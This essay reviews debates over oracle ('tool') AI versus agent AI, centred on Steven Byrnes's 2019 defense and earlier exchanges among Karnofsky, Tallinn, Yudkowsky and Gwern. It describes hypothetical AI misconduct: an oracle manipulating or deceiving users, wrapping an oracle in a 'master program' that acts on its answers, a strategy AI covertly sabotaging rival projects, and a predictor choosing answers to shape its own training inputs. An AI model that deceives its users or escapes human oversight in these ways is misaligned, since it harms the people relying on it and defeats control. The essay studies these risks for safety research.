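# Steve Byrnes's Defense of Oracle and Tool AI Research

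## The tool AI debate between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky, 2011–2012

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes posted the essay "In defense of Oracle ('Tool') AI research" on the discussion site LessWrong on August 7, 2019. Byrnes argues that AI which only answers questions deserves safety research, even if AI that acts is more useful. He concedes that nobody knows how to build a question-answering system safely, and disputes only the objection that the work is pointless because competition will lead developers to build AI that acts anyway.

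An oracle AI only answers questions. An agent AI takes actions itself, such as sending messages, running code or moving machines. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, introduced the term "tool AI" for software that works out options and displays them without wanting anything. Byrnes uses the term for an oracle that does not improve itself. The debate was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work that people can do.

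The worry about agents is that a powerful system given a goal will take whatever actions score best on it, ignoring anything the programmer forgot to include. If the system is more capable than people, they may be unable to stop it once they see the mistake. The Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit around the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, hoped to work out in advance how to give an AI goals compatible with human values. It called such a system Friendly AI. Karnofsky wondered whether anyone needed to build a system that takes actions at all.

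### A program that calculates and reports

In a phone call in May 2011, Karnofsky asked Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who took the Institute's side, why a computer that can calculate what the world will look like after each possible action shouldn't just report the result instead of acting on it. Tallinn answered that the calculation itself may have side effects, since a powerful enough system might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to reach or check its answer. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains an edited transcript of the call and about six weeks of emails that followed.

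Karnofsky thought this assumed a particular kind of machine, one that rewrites its own code and gathers its own resources. He gave arithmetic as a counterexample. Computers overtook people at it almost overnight, just by running procedures that people already understood, faster and more reliably. He thought the same might happen with prediction once somebody understood it well enough to program it.

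His model for the finished product was Google Maps. The user enters a destination, the software compares routes and shows the best one, and the user follows it, changes the constraints or ignores it. Maps does not drive the car. On May 18 Karnofsky wrote the idea out as a few lines of pseudocode, a program in outline:

1. The program reads the user's request and builds a scoring rule from it, the `utility_function`. Karnofsky assumed a human level of skill at understanding what the speaker wants.
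2. It starts a loop over a fixed list, `$all_possible_actions`.
3. For each action, `prediction_function` takes the action and a fixed dataset, larger than any person could process, and returns the outcome to expect. Karnofsky imagined the human method of prediction running on better hardware.
4. The scoring rule turns that outcome into a number.
5. If the number beats the best so far, the program stores it together with the action.
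6. After the loop, `report($leading_action)` displays the winner, breaks it into parts and shows what the program predicts for different times and under different assumptions.

The whole thing comes to one formula and a print command:

`best = argmax over a in actions of score(predict(a, data))`

No line of the code executes `best`. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function had to do anything that existing people and computers could not. When he asked Tallinn which function worried him, Tallinn named the same one. Tallinn later called it a rug with all the potential issues swept under it, because they had defined the system as an AGI and then put nearly all of its intelligence in that function.

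A year later, Karnofsky made the idea part of a long public critique of the Singularity Institute. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a LessWrong post, reproduces the passage, which describes a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both start by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given the existing data. The tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate effects and the other high-scoring actions, while the agent executes the action. Karnofsky believed that nearly all existing software lets programmers separate the calculation from the execution, so they can choose to display the results instead of acting on them. For example, Watson, the IBM program that played *Jeopardy!*, could just as well have listed its candidate answers with their scores.

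Karnofsky was careful to distinguish a tool from the oracles the Institute had already considered. As he read its writers, they pictured an oracle as either a hostile agent that people hold in a box or an agent whose goals leave it "wishing" to answer helpfully, and designing such goals would be about as hard as Friendly AI itself. He argued that a tool has no wishes, so there is no agent to contain and there are no goals to get right. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect trickery, because neither of its two steps is an instruction to bring anything about. If more data would help, the tool could report that and propose how to collect it. People could also ask it for help with Friendly AI, which might make all the earlier theory obsolete.

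### Tallinn's master program

In his best argument of 2011, Tallinn imagined a predictor good enough to work out improvements to its own code but which, for whatever reason, does not make them. He wrote that such a system is unstable because someone need only connect a trivial "master" program to it, leaving the predictor itself unchanged. The master has a measurable goal. It queries the predictor for the best next step, carries out the answer and repeats the process. In his example, the master repeatedly queries the predictor for which packets of data to send over the internet to minimize the oxygen in the atmosphere. Another master might query it for better code and install it. In the pseudocode, this only requires replacing `report` with `execute` and putting a loop around the whole.

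Karnofsky replied that the extension was "probably though not definitely" trivial, since a program that can only send packets may accomplish less than a well-funded person with a body. He also agreed that the tool would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. But he disputed that research on Friendly AI would help. A greedy owner would ask the tool for superweapons, control it tightly, and not bother with Friendliness. An owner with good intentions who was willing to accept checks from other people would be safe without it. He remarked that hooking Maps up to a car is neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person.

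Tallinn then argued that where several groups own such systems, competition puts each under pressure to improve its predictor and to cut the time the machine spends waiting for a human. Karnofsky accepted that the pressure would exist but thought it hardly relevant, because the first reckless owner to switch a system on would probably win outright. That reply depends heavily on the guess that a lead of a week or so would be decisive. If several developers have comparable systems for years, they compete partly by cutting the waiting time. In the 2012 critique, Karnofsky added that anyone who launches an agent to win a race is already ignoring ordinary caution and would hardly slow down for Friendliness theory, so the remedy is security against such launches.

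In late June, Tallinn restated Karnofsky's view as at least 99% confidence in three claims together: the first AGI would be a tool of this kind, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to create another sort of AGI. Tallinn put the probability of all three below 10%, and probably below 1% after weighing the evidence. Karnofsky replied that this was not exactly his position but captured his main intuitions. He attributed their differences more to philosophy and guesses about how people behave than to computer science.

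### Yudkowsky's reply

LessWrong's *Tool AI* index page dates the 2012 critique to May 11 and lists a reply five days later, *Tools versus agents* by the researcher Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong imagined an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans: kill all humans, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A person who sees both on a screen can refuse the first. Armstrong worried that people's expected reactions could shape which plans they see.

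Yudkowsky (2012) gave his own answer on June 12 in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, arguing that building a tool would still require the Institute's kind of work. He argued that tools and agents both need a predictive model of the world, that programmers have to get either system to find the user inside that model, and that someone has to check that the mathematics matches its English description. He granted that leaving out self-modification removes one dimension of the problem, but only one. He compared Karnofsky's view to supposing that a specialist who optimizes sales for an orange company could not do the same for bananas.

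Yudkowsky then counted four "magical" components in the pseudocode, meaning only that nobody had said how they work. One identifies what the user wants, one predicts consequences, one finds a good plan without trying every plan, and one explains the result. Karnofsky had named all of these except the planner, because his loop runs through all possible actions.

No real planner can check every possible plan. With ten options at each of twenty steps, there are already 10^20 plans. Google Maps does not check every route either. Yudkowsky would have built it on a search method such as weighted A\*, which follows promising routes first and guarantees only a result within a known factor of the best. His other example was the Rubik's Cube, where a computer can work out the exact result of any sequence of moves. It still took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another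 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. Finding the shortest solution for each position was still out of reach when he wrote. For open-ended questions about the world, the answer therefore depends on both the scoring rule and which plans the search can easily generate. This point is damaging because someone could get the scoring rule exactly right and still know little about what the tool will propose.

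Yudkowsky also used the cube to argue against Karnofsky's picture of human prediction on faster hardware. People found 20-move solutions by doing original research and writing new code, not by ordinary planning, and he expected that a tool able to beat them would have to do the same.

Yudkowsky also questioned whether people could understand what a tool displays. If someone asks why the chess program Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a search tree of billions of move sequences. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people cannot verify for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted. He argued that after a dozen answers they had to take on faith, the builders would want the scoring rule to require understandable plans. The program would then be choosing what to tell people based on how the answer would affect them.

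Yudkowsky borrowed an illustration from a commenter. A patient asks how to get rid of his disease most cheaply. The program answers that he won't, that he will die soon and unavoidably, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The predicted reaction is that he kills himself, which eliminates the disease at no cost. A comment in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* explains that the builders defined a good answer as one that is technically correct and cheap, without counting the patient's death. Other ways of scoring answers lead to other failures. If the program scores answers by how good the outcome is, a false statement scores highest whenever believing it leads people to the best outcome. Scoring by the user's happiness favors answers that talk him into taking drugs. Yudkowsky did not claim that any one of these failures was certain.

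Karnofsky has a partial defense here. In his pseudocode the score attaches to actions for the user to take, while the report is a fixed procedure that nobody scores, so the patient's case requires a different program, one that rates its own answers. The defense has a hole, though, which a commenter under *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* came close to finding. `prediction_function` might estimate what happens if people carry out an action, or what happens if the computer *outputs* that action. On the second reading the reader's response to the display is already part of the predicted outcome, and manipulation can pay without anybody having scored the wording. Another commenter suggested a repair: have the program plan for an imaginary user who always does as it recommends, so that deceiving him gains nothing. Such a tool would recommend the drugs openly. (Byrnes later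 had to deal with self-fulfilling predictions as a problem in training oracles.)

Yudkowsky's remaining point was more about economics than safety. Karnofsky had told Tallinn that pretty much all software to date works like Google Maps, by making suggestions to people. Yudkowsky countered with many examples of software that acts without asking: computers reallocate their memory, cars change their fuel mix, factory robots move, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Software that talks to people is more noticeable, but it makes up a small part of all code, and elsewhere human advice usually costs too much or adds too little. This observation led to the competitiveness objection, which holds that safe oracles will not protect anyone because agents are more useful and someone will build them. The essayist Gwern Branwen later made that case at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be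 Agent AIs*, and Byrnes answers it with five arguments.

Even so, Yudkowsky never said that the tool was the wrong design. He thought a planning oracle might turn out to be the best choice, but he wanted specialists to make that judgment. Karnofsky had complained that the Institute published practically nothing on the idea, and Yudkowsky replied that it had not been the obvious solution to two founders of the field, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, either.

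### AIXI, interfaces and Karnofsky's later view

Karnofsky tried to describe tool AI more precisely in the comments, using AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's formal model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it in full, so Karnofsky supposed that someone had found an efficient approximation. The tool version would calculate AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form by a fixed method, and answer questions about its effects, but it would have no code for implementing anything. People would study the output and adjust the goal until the policy looked safe and desirable, then carry it out by other means. After enough successful rounds, they could automate more of the process. Karnofsky claimed that learning by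 experiment like this is better than working out a theory of Friendliness before any AGI exists.

Yudkowsky objected that nobody could read AIXI's predictions, which are a sum over a huge set of programs. Each program may represent the world in its own way, as atoms, quantum fields or something with no human name, and they share only a forecast of the next sensory input. For the same reason, a programmer can program AIXI to maximize anything computed from its inputs, but not to bring about a state of the outside world. Yudkowsky called specifying that kind of goal an unsolved problem even for a toy universe. He also argued that "what will be the effect on X?" means "which effects that I care about?" Suppose one of two plans for getting a grandmother out of a burning house destroys her music collection. A program that lacks the information that music is valuable may describe the two plans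 as equivalent, and one that lists every consequence will never finish. Yudkowsky thought a superhuman oracle with readable thoughts was conceivable but at the least hard to build.

Karnofsky said that he had picked AIXI for its clarity, not as a promising path. He granted that both problems sounded very hard in the abstract, but said that ordinary software solves them all the time. Google Maps works from limited inputs, and although a dump of its calculations would mean nothing to him, its route map lets him see what it predicts and roughly why. He argued that developers had always found it easier to build such interfaces and iterate than to prove a program safe before running it, and he asked why AGI should reverse that.

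Yudkowsky answered that Google Maps is not comparable to a human brain, and that AI does not come from generalizing ordinary programs. He cited the winning entry in Netflix's million-dollar contest for movie recommendations, a blend of 107 algorithms, as a program whose reasons would be much harder to understand. He planned to keep parts of an AI understandable to its programmers, and guessed that this might be 30% of the total difficulty. Karnofsky suspected that the Netflix team did have good interfaces, and he asked for detailed cases in which the tool approach had failed. Both men wanted an AI that people can understand, but they still disagreed about whether experience with ordinary software was evidence that they would get one. In 2012 neither had a system close to AGI to examine.

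Machine learning later moved Karnofsky toward Yudkowsky's position on this question. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that he had once thought the tool–agent distinction was a strong candidate for explaining why AI experts seemed unworried, but that he had since met more of them. In the longer document behind that post, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that he had not seen AI researchers use arguments like his, even in response to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. This made him doubt that the distinction mattered much.

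He also gave technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding outputs or actions that score well, might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Reinforcement learning and deep learning, which trains large neural networks, also seemed to make the transparency he had counted on extremely hard to achieve. He had recognized both possibilities in 2012 but thought them unlikely. He still gave the tool approach some chance, but he now saw a greater risk that it would be infeasible.

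## The competitiveness objection and Byrnes's five answers, 2016–2019

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that tool AI would lose to agent AI even if tool AI worked. He thought agents would be worth more because they do a job instead of advising on it, and would become more intelligent because much of learning is choosing what to do next. Byrnes's 2019 post replies mainly to the economic reason.

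### The cost of waiting for a person

The economic reason rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step of a process helps only in proportion to the time that step takes. Gwern applied it to high-frequency trading, one of Yudkowsky's examples of software that acts without human approval. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the algorithm can never make the whole process more than twice as fast.

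If the person's share of the original delay is `h` and the algorithm becomes `s` times faster, the whole process speeds up by

`1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)`

A slower decision might need one second from the person and one from the machine. With a machine ten times faster, it takes 1.1 seconds instead of 2, a speed-up of about 1.8. With a machine a hundred times faster, it takes 1.01 seconds, a speed-up of just under 2. Removing the person would have doubled the speed with the original machine, but with the fastest one it makes the process 101 times as fast. So the pressure to automate grows as the machine gets faster, and a firm may accept a replacement that is worse than the person in most respects as long as it is quick.

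People can also add errors. In "advanced chess", players compete with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, from around 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and players still contributed mainly by preparing openings.

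The argument is much weaker where the person is not the slow part of the process. If a program proposes drugs and doctors then spend years on trials, an hour of human review adds almost no delay, and by the same formula removing it gains almost nothing. Gwern also allowed that laws, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expected the pressure to remain. Some firms plainly tolerate the risk of disaster. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), the researcher Kaj Sotala took the case of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 through a software glitch, as a sign that some companies will give AI control of their business if the potential profit is large enough.

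### Action as a way of learning

Gwern's argument about intelligence begins with a short proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so it can match any tool where action is useless and beat it where action helps. He assumed that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and looks far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. He also noted that someone could accept all this and still think tools and agents equally intelligent. The proof shows only that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. It does not show how large the difference is, and it does not address safety.

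Gwern relied on examples from machine learning to show the size of the advantage. Suppose a program has to find the point between 0 and 1 where the right answer changes from "no" to "yes", to within 0.01. If it gets labeled points at random, it needs on the order of a hundred. If it can choose each point, it can halve the remaining interval every time and needs only seven. On toy problems like this, if ε is the permitted error, the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε when the points are random and only with log(1/ε) when the program chooses them.

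Real tasks can be even harder. A file of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips for a tool to learn from, while an agent can try its best movement and improve on it. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Gwern also counted many smaller choices as actions, such as which part of an image to examine, how long to keep computing and how to design the network. He admitted that such systems are harder to build and can need much more computation to train.

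Most of this does not count against an oracle in Byrnes's sense. A program that decides which part of a picture to examine changes nothing outside the computer, and AlphaGo played its practice games inside a computer. Developers could use nearly all of these methods to build a stronger oracle, as long as the finished system only displays answers. They would give up a system that runs its own experiments in the world and learns from the results without waiting for people. Armstrong had already judged in *Tools versus agents* that agents are much more useful for plans that involve research and experiments. Developers would give up more with a tool that does not improve itself, because it also cannot redesign itself or choose its own training data.

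Gwern also used Karnofsky's favorite example, Google Maps, against him. Drivers follow its routes, so its answers change the traffic it then measures, and Gwern presumed that Google constantly tests variants on users to increase usage. On that description, Google Maps is already a kind of agent, and drivers carry out its actions.

### Bootstrapping

Byrnes accepted that agents can do "more and better and faster", but he thought the coordination argument was backwards. His first answer, in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, was bootstrapping. If an oracle isn't powerful enough, people can ask it how to build a better one, make the changes themselves and repeat. They can also ask it how to design a safe agent.

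Gwern had written that a tool cannot bootstrap itself, since it only makes its best guess from a fixed dataset. Byrnes proposes that people do the bootstrapping by running the experiments the oracle recommends and feeding back the results. This is a decent reply to the argument about intelligence but a poor one to the argument about speed. In every round, someone has to read the advice, check it and carry it out, so Amdahl's law now applies to AI research itself. If a rival already runs agents that do the same research unattended, the oracle's owners will probably fall further behind with each round. Bootstrapping can work for a group with a long head start, but otherwise something has to hold the rivals back, which is again the coordination problem.

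Asking the oracle for a safe agent is less vulnerable to this problem, because one good answer might be enough. But this makes the oracle a step toward agents, whereas Byrnes's next three answers treat it as the end goal. He seems to have written the answers for different readers. He later edited the post to add that people who want an all-powerful benevolent AI should also support oracle research, because of bootstrapping.

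A commenter wondered how an oracle could answer highly technical questions about technology that nobody has invented and still be too weak for its users' needs. The commenter thought that building such an oracle would be the hard part. If so, the later rounds of bootstrapping may be easy, but the step to a powerful agent may be just as easy for everyone else.

### Whether to stop at oracles

Byrnes's second answer was that society has to solve the coordination problem eventually, whatever it builds first. He could not foresee a time when people know how to make AGI safe but nobody can make a more powerful, less safe version. An agent that limits its side effects will achieve less than one that doesn't. Likewise, an "act-based" agent (the AI researcher Paul Christiano's term for one that does what its user would want at each step) will achieve less than one that pursues a goal by any route.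 Somebody will always have a reason to try the more powerful design, so at some point people have to stop relying on technical solutions and agree not to go further. Byrnes hoped they would get the main benefits of AGI before then, such as automated invention and help with thinking clearly about decisions. He argued that oracles can provide those benefits, so people could stop there.

If Byrnes's premise is right, some stopping point is necessary, but it doesn't follow that oracles are the best one. The temptation to break an agreement depends on the gap between what it permits and what it forbids, and an oracle-only agreement forbids a lot. It would rule out even a version of Siri that could call an ambulance on request, which Byrnes told a commenter would definitely be an agent. An agreement that allowed cautious agents would leave less to gain by cheating, so to prefer oracles, Byrnes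 needs a reason why the stricter agreement would still be easier to keep.

One commenter rejected the idea of stopping and argued that the only stable outcome is a "singleton", Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-making power at the top of the world order. The commenter hoped somebody was seriously considering a dictator AI that carries out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) describes CEV roughly as the values people share when at their best. Even if everyone had a brain implant connected to a private oracle, the commenter saw no reason why this would last, because an unconstrained agent will essentially always be more capable than a person with an oracle. Another commenter added that the same is true of a person working with an agent.

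Byrnes had written that hardly anyone took the idea of a benevolent dictator seriously any more. He called the comment enlightening and asked where people argue for the view, and the commenter pointed to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The argument is less damaging than it sounds, because a world government would also be a singleton in Bostrom's sense and could enforce an oracle-only rule. But the comment makes it hard to believe in a permanent agreement among many independent powers, each with a standing incentive to defect.

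### The rogue employee

Byrnes's first reason for preferring oracles was that they might pose a technical barrier to what he most wanted to prevent, an AGI that roams free and reshapes the world with no person in the loop. If a company builds a well-behaved agent that asks permission before it acts, a rogue employee could switch off the permission step and the restraints, and set the agent to fill the universe with hedonium, matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Byrnes saw no technical barrier to this. He thought that converting an oracle would take more work, though the barrier was "probably not that high" and might not exist, depending on how the builders construct the oracle and control access to it.

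The obvious way around the barrier is Tallinn's master program, a loop that carries out a predictor's answers. If the employee can query the oracle automatically and connect the loop to the internet, very little of the barrier remains. The company can make this difficult by keeping the machine off every network, showing answers only on a monitor and limiting the number of questions. Someone who has to copy the answers by hand can build only a slow agent. But a company can restrict an agent in much the same way, and those controls no longer apply once a thief has taken a copy of either system.

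Byrnes told the commenter who asked about Siri that an oracle would probably have no internet connection, but that this was only a second layer of protection. The first was to design the oracle so that it would choose not to use a connection even if it had one. The master program gets around that layer too, because its loop uses the connection while the oracle only answers questions.

How dangerous the result would be depends on whether Gwern was right that practice at acting makes a big difference. If he was, an oracle in a loop will be a clumsy agent, and the employee will have a lot of training left to do. But oracles will also be well behind agents, so the incentive to build agents will be strong. If oracles are nearly as capable as agents, they can compete, but a few lines of code may be enough to turn one into an agent. Byrnes would like oracles to be both hard to convert and competitive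 with agents, but oracles that are harder to convert tend to be less competitive.

### Pixels on a screen

Byrnes put more weight on his fourth answer, a simple rule: "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." Outside auditors would have at least a chance of verifying compliance. A rule for agents would have to define how low an agent's impact must be, or how closely it must follow its user's wishes, and he expected any such rule to be complicated, blurry and impossible to enforce.

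He added four clarifications. Enforcing the rule everywhere and forever would be hard, but less hard than enforcing the alternatives. The rule would not remove every existential risk, so it would have to work alongside other controls and forms of governance. It assumes there will be superintelligent oracles that always give honest, non-manipulative answers. It would ban only AGI agents that model the world, not narrow robots and automated systems, though he was not sure exactly how to draw that line.

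A commenter objected that an oracle allowed to change only pixels could do nothing, because it also has to change the voltages in its transistors, the electromagnetic field around the monitor and the firing of neurons in whoever reads the screen. Byrnes replied that the post assumes an oracle that doesn't exploit such channels, for example by sending radio signals with its memory chips. The objection is weak as a point about auditing, because an inspector can check for cables and transmitters without a theory of physics. The effect on the reader's neurons is more serious, because people act on what they read.

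Another commenter raised this directly, quoting Sotala's paper "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk" on how a person who is technically in the loop may make little difference. In his 2016 post, Sotala listed what such a person may lack: time, opportunity, motivation, intelligence or the confidence to overrule a system with a good record. Following the system's advice also protects the person from blame. Operators of some missile defenses already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. He also described robots that locate snipers and point them out to soldiers. If the soldiers trust the robot enough to shoot wherever it points, giving it a gun would change little.

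In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) applied the point to companies. An AI might officially only advise a corporation, but if its advice had never been wrong, nobody would want to risk their job by ignoring it. In one of his scenarios, Google makes increasingly questionable decisions on the advice of a strategy AI, while code written by that AI quietly sabotages other AI projects. An auditor who checked only the strategy AI's outputs might find only text.

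Byrnes's assumption that the oracle is honest gives him a partial defense. An honest oracle would explain what the sabotage code does if somebody asked, and an unthinking company is safer with an honest adviser than with a scheming one. But this defense works only if people ask the right questions, and the rule doesn't make them ask.

### Enforcing the line

The clarification about narrow AI caused the most trouble. A commenter imagined a government or corporation that has gained from every upgrade to its AI systems for years and is then asked to skip the next one because it would produce a general intelligence. The organization will insist that the upgraded system is still narrow AI, especially if a competitor might make the upgrade first. The system is already running part of the organization, because Byrnes's rule allows narrow agents. Complying would mean either giving up the upgrade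 or taking away powers the system already has, which is harder than never granting them.

The commenter cited Goertzel and Pitt, two AGI developers who had argued in 2012 that governments were very unlikely to ban AGI. They believed that narrow AI and AGI differ in kind, but they could not devise a test to tell them apart. A workshop of about a dozen AGI experts, convened largely to devise such tests, had reached no definite conclusion. Goertzel and Pitt asked how intelligent a call-center chatbot or a house-cleaning robot would have to be before a government banned it. They also asked whether, if a government banned AI-based trading, anyone would stop a hedge fund programmer from replacing the approved linear regression with something more effective.

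They also considered timing, and defined an "AGI Sputnik" moment as an achievement that convinces the public and policymakers that useful human-level AGI is within reach. Before that moment, the dangers look speculative, while the profits from narrow AI look real. Afterward, AGI looks so valuable that some countries will pursue it whatever the others agree to. AGI research is also harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear test. They feared that a failed ban could be worse than none, because it might move the work to countries that care less about safety.

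These arguments show that the term "AGI" in Byrnes's rule is vague. It is easy to tell whether a system only outputs pixels, but someone first has to decide whether the system is an AGI. A rule that allowed cautious agents would require the same decision, plus a second one about whether the agent is cautious enough. Byrnes's comparison still holds because his rule has one fewer vague boundary, but the case for calling it a bright line is much weaker.

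Byrnes called the references very interesting and the points very important. He said he had been arguing that one coordination problem is harder than another, and agreed that this is "moot" if both are impossible to solve. When he asked whether the commenter had a long-term scenario in which things go well, the commenter replied "No idea", with a smile. The commenter preferred to pursue many kinds of safety research, build influence in the organizations that will make the decisions, and wait until the situation was clearer.

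A more practical suggestion was to regulate computer chips. A commenter pointed out that only a few places make them, and that large server farms are expensive and easier to detect because of their electricity use. Governments could then restrict AI research without giving up existing narrow AI or watching every programmer. The commenter warned that the plan could backfire if unused computing power built up and then allowed a sudden jump in capability. Limits on chips would make hidden projects easier to find, which is a good answer to Goertzel and Pitt. But they would not favor oracles over agents, because the same chips can run either as readily. They would also do little to stop an employee from attaching a master program to an oracle that already has the chips it needs.

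### A temporary solution

Byrnes took his fifth answer from Christiano, who had written that a solution need last at most "until all contemporary thinking about AI has been thoroughly obsoleted" and saw no strong case for planning much further ahead. Applied to oracles, this means they need to keep the world safe only until people and oracles together have better ideas. Byrnes hated this argument. He called it a cop-out and an excuse to plow ahead recklessly with no plan, but he admitted that it seemed to contain a kernel of truth.

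Relying on oracles only temporarily makes the other answers somewhat easier to defend. A stopping point that would fail after fifty years might hold for five, and a modest technical barrier may be enough for a short time. But the same reasoning supports relying temporarily on cautious agents, which would probably produce new ideas faster. And if agents improve quickly, the oracles' owners may have very little time to ask their questions.

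## Whether a safe oracle can be built, and why Byrnes changed his mind, 2019–2023

In all five arguments, Byrnes assumes that a safe oracle can be built. The commenter who hoped for a dictator AI objected that nobody knows how to build an oracle that isn't secretly an agent, and that doing so "seems just as hard as all the other problems". In the commenter's experience, the idea sounds plausible in words but fails when one tries to turn it into an algorithm. Byrnes replied that he was assuming a solution to the technical problem and hadn't claimed that a safe oracle was easier to build than a safe agent. But he added, without much confidence, that he saw some ways to build safe oracles that would not also produce safe agents. He had described them in two other posts that summer.

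### A predictor with no concept of itself

In July 2019, in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes proposed hiding parts of a dataset, such as everything on the internet, and training a system only to predict the hidden parts from the rest. This is self-supervised learning, and his early example was OpenAI's language model GPT-2. To predict well across so much material, a system needs a world-model, which represents how the world works and what will happen next.

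Byrnes wanted a world-model in which the system has no special place. The model might include the fact, learned from news reports, that a supercomputer in Mexico is running an AI project. But nothing in it would mark that project as "me" or the project's output as "my action". He reasoned that a system can't scheme to change the world if it has no information that it can change the world.

People would query the model through ordinary interface code. To look for a cancer cure, the code would search for the least improbable scenario in which somebody discovers one within ten years:

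`answer = the scenario s with the highest P(s), among scenarios that contain a cure`

The output might describe a university scientist who combines an immune therapy with a blood therapy and finds that the two together cure all cancers. People would then try the combination themselves. A commenter thought this sounded like Karnofsky's tool AI, and Byrnes agreed that it was the same genre. But Karnofsky's program ranks actions by how well their outcomes score, while this one ranks scenarios by how likely they are, which favors cures that human scientists might plausibly find.

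A likely scenario can still leave out something vital, such as that the treatment also causes a plague. Byrnes suggested asking follow-up questions about side effects and rejecting scenarios with extremely small probabilities. He also noticed that once the oracle is famous, the most likely route to an Alzheimer's cure may be that the scientists in Mexico ask their oracle. The answer would then depend on what the world-model predicts an oracle would say. To avoid this, he would ask for a cure found by people with no access to an AI oracle.

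One commenter agreed that such a system would probably be safe but objected that "we have no idea how to do this". The commenter expected Byrnes's examples to develop self-models, because representing its own effects on the world often helps a predictor. In response, Byrnes withdrew two claims, including that any fixed computation without further inputs would qualify. He still hoped that programmers could label some variables as information about the world and others as information about the system, then verify that the two never mix. That would be very hard in a neural network, where training rather than a programmer determines what each variable represents.

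Another commenter pointed out that evolution has no concept of itself and still produces organisms that preserve themselves. Byrnes distinguished planning ahead from repeating whatever happened to work, as bacteria do, and considered only planning unusually dangerous. The commenter countered with a program that fills memory with zeros, stumbles on security holes and eventually kills all life with radiation. The commenter admitted that this story involved a lot of luck, and Byrnes's argument is the stronger one.

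A third objection was more damaging to his case for oracles. If a design requires a powerful model of the entire world, somebody will very soon use that model to build an agent. They need only add something like Tallinn's master program. Byrnes answered with his argument that people have to stop somewhere, but the technical barrier between oracles and agents still seems low.

### Four constraints

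By August 2019 Byrnes no longer thought self-unawareness was necessary. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* he explained that a system may need to keep track of how it came to believe something in order to build a good world-model. He also thought he could get a safe oracle without it, under four constraints:

1. The system answers questions and does nothing else.
2. People ask only about hypothetical worlds, for example how someone might design a better solar cell if there were no AGIs.
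3. Developers choose the training data and their order in advance, then freeze the world-model after training. The oracle cannot request data, ask follow-up questions or run simulations.
4. Questions go through the system's existing gap-filling function, with some code wrapped around it, instead of a new interface.

His safety claim was fairly narrow. He argued that such a system would not use its world-model to plan for consequences in the real world. The obvious worry is that a system built to predict well would manipulate people into giving it files that are easy to predict, such as endless zeros. Byrnes answered with an argument about gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. After each wrong prediction, the method adjusts the network's parameters, `θ`, so that it would have been more likely to get that particular answer right:

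`θ ← θ − η · gradient of loss(prediction(x; θ), y)`

Here `x` is the visible data, `y` is the hidden part and `η` is the size of the adjustment. The developers fixed both `x` and `y` before training, so nothing in the formula depends on how a prediction affects later files. If a tendency to bring about easier files appeared by chance, further training would be just as likely to remove it as to keep it.

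This is a good argument about what training rewards, but a weaker one about what a trained system will do, because training can also produce habits it does not reward. Byrnes soon added a note that he was less confident in the argument.

### How a predictor could start to manipulate

Less than two weeks later, in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, Byrnes described how the argument might fail. Suppose developers ask the system to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is ...", then train it on journal articles about whatever material it names. Its answers now determine its inputs. The failure happens in five steps:

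1. To predict the next word, the system has to look further ahead. Whether "a" or "an" follows "I bought" depends on the word after that. So it compares longer stretches of text.
2. It learns from experience that articles about the named material come next.
3. It considers two continuations, one with pyrite and then an article about pyrite, the other with hematite and then an article about hematite.
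4. Articles about pyrite tend to be confusing and implausible, while those about hematite are clear. The hematite continuation therefore hangs together better.
5. The system answers "hematite", partly because of what that answer will cause.

A commenter objected that this is a mistake in handling probabilities. Suppose the system gives pyrite a probability of 60% and hematite 40%. A thousand confusing articles might follow "pyrite" and only ten predictable ones might follow "hematite", with the articles in each group equally likely. Each pyrite continuation then has a probability of 0.06%, and each hematite continuation 4%. A system that outputs the most likely continuation will choose hematite. But the thousand pyrite continuations add up to 60%, so a system that samples from its probabilities will answer "pyrite" 60% of the time, as it should.

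Byrnes accepted the logic but expected practical systems to judge a handful of scenarios by rules of thumb, as people do, and to make this kind of error sometimes. The commenter replied that recent language models did not seem to have the problem when trained in the most straightforward way. Byrnes left the question for someone to test by experiment.

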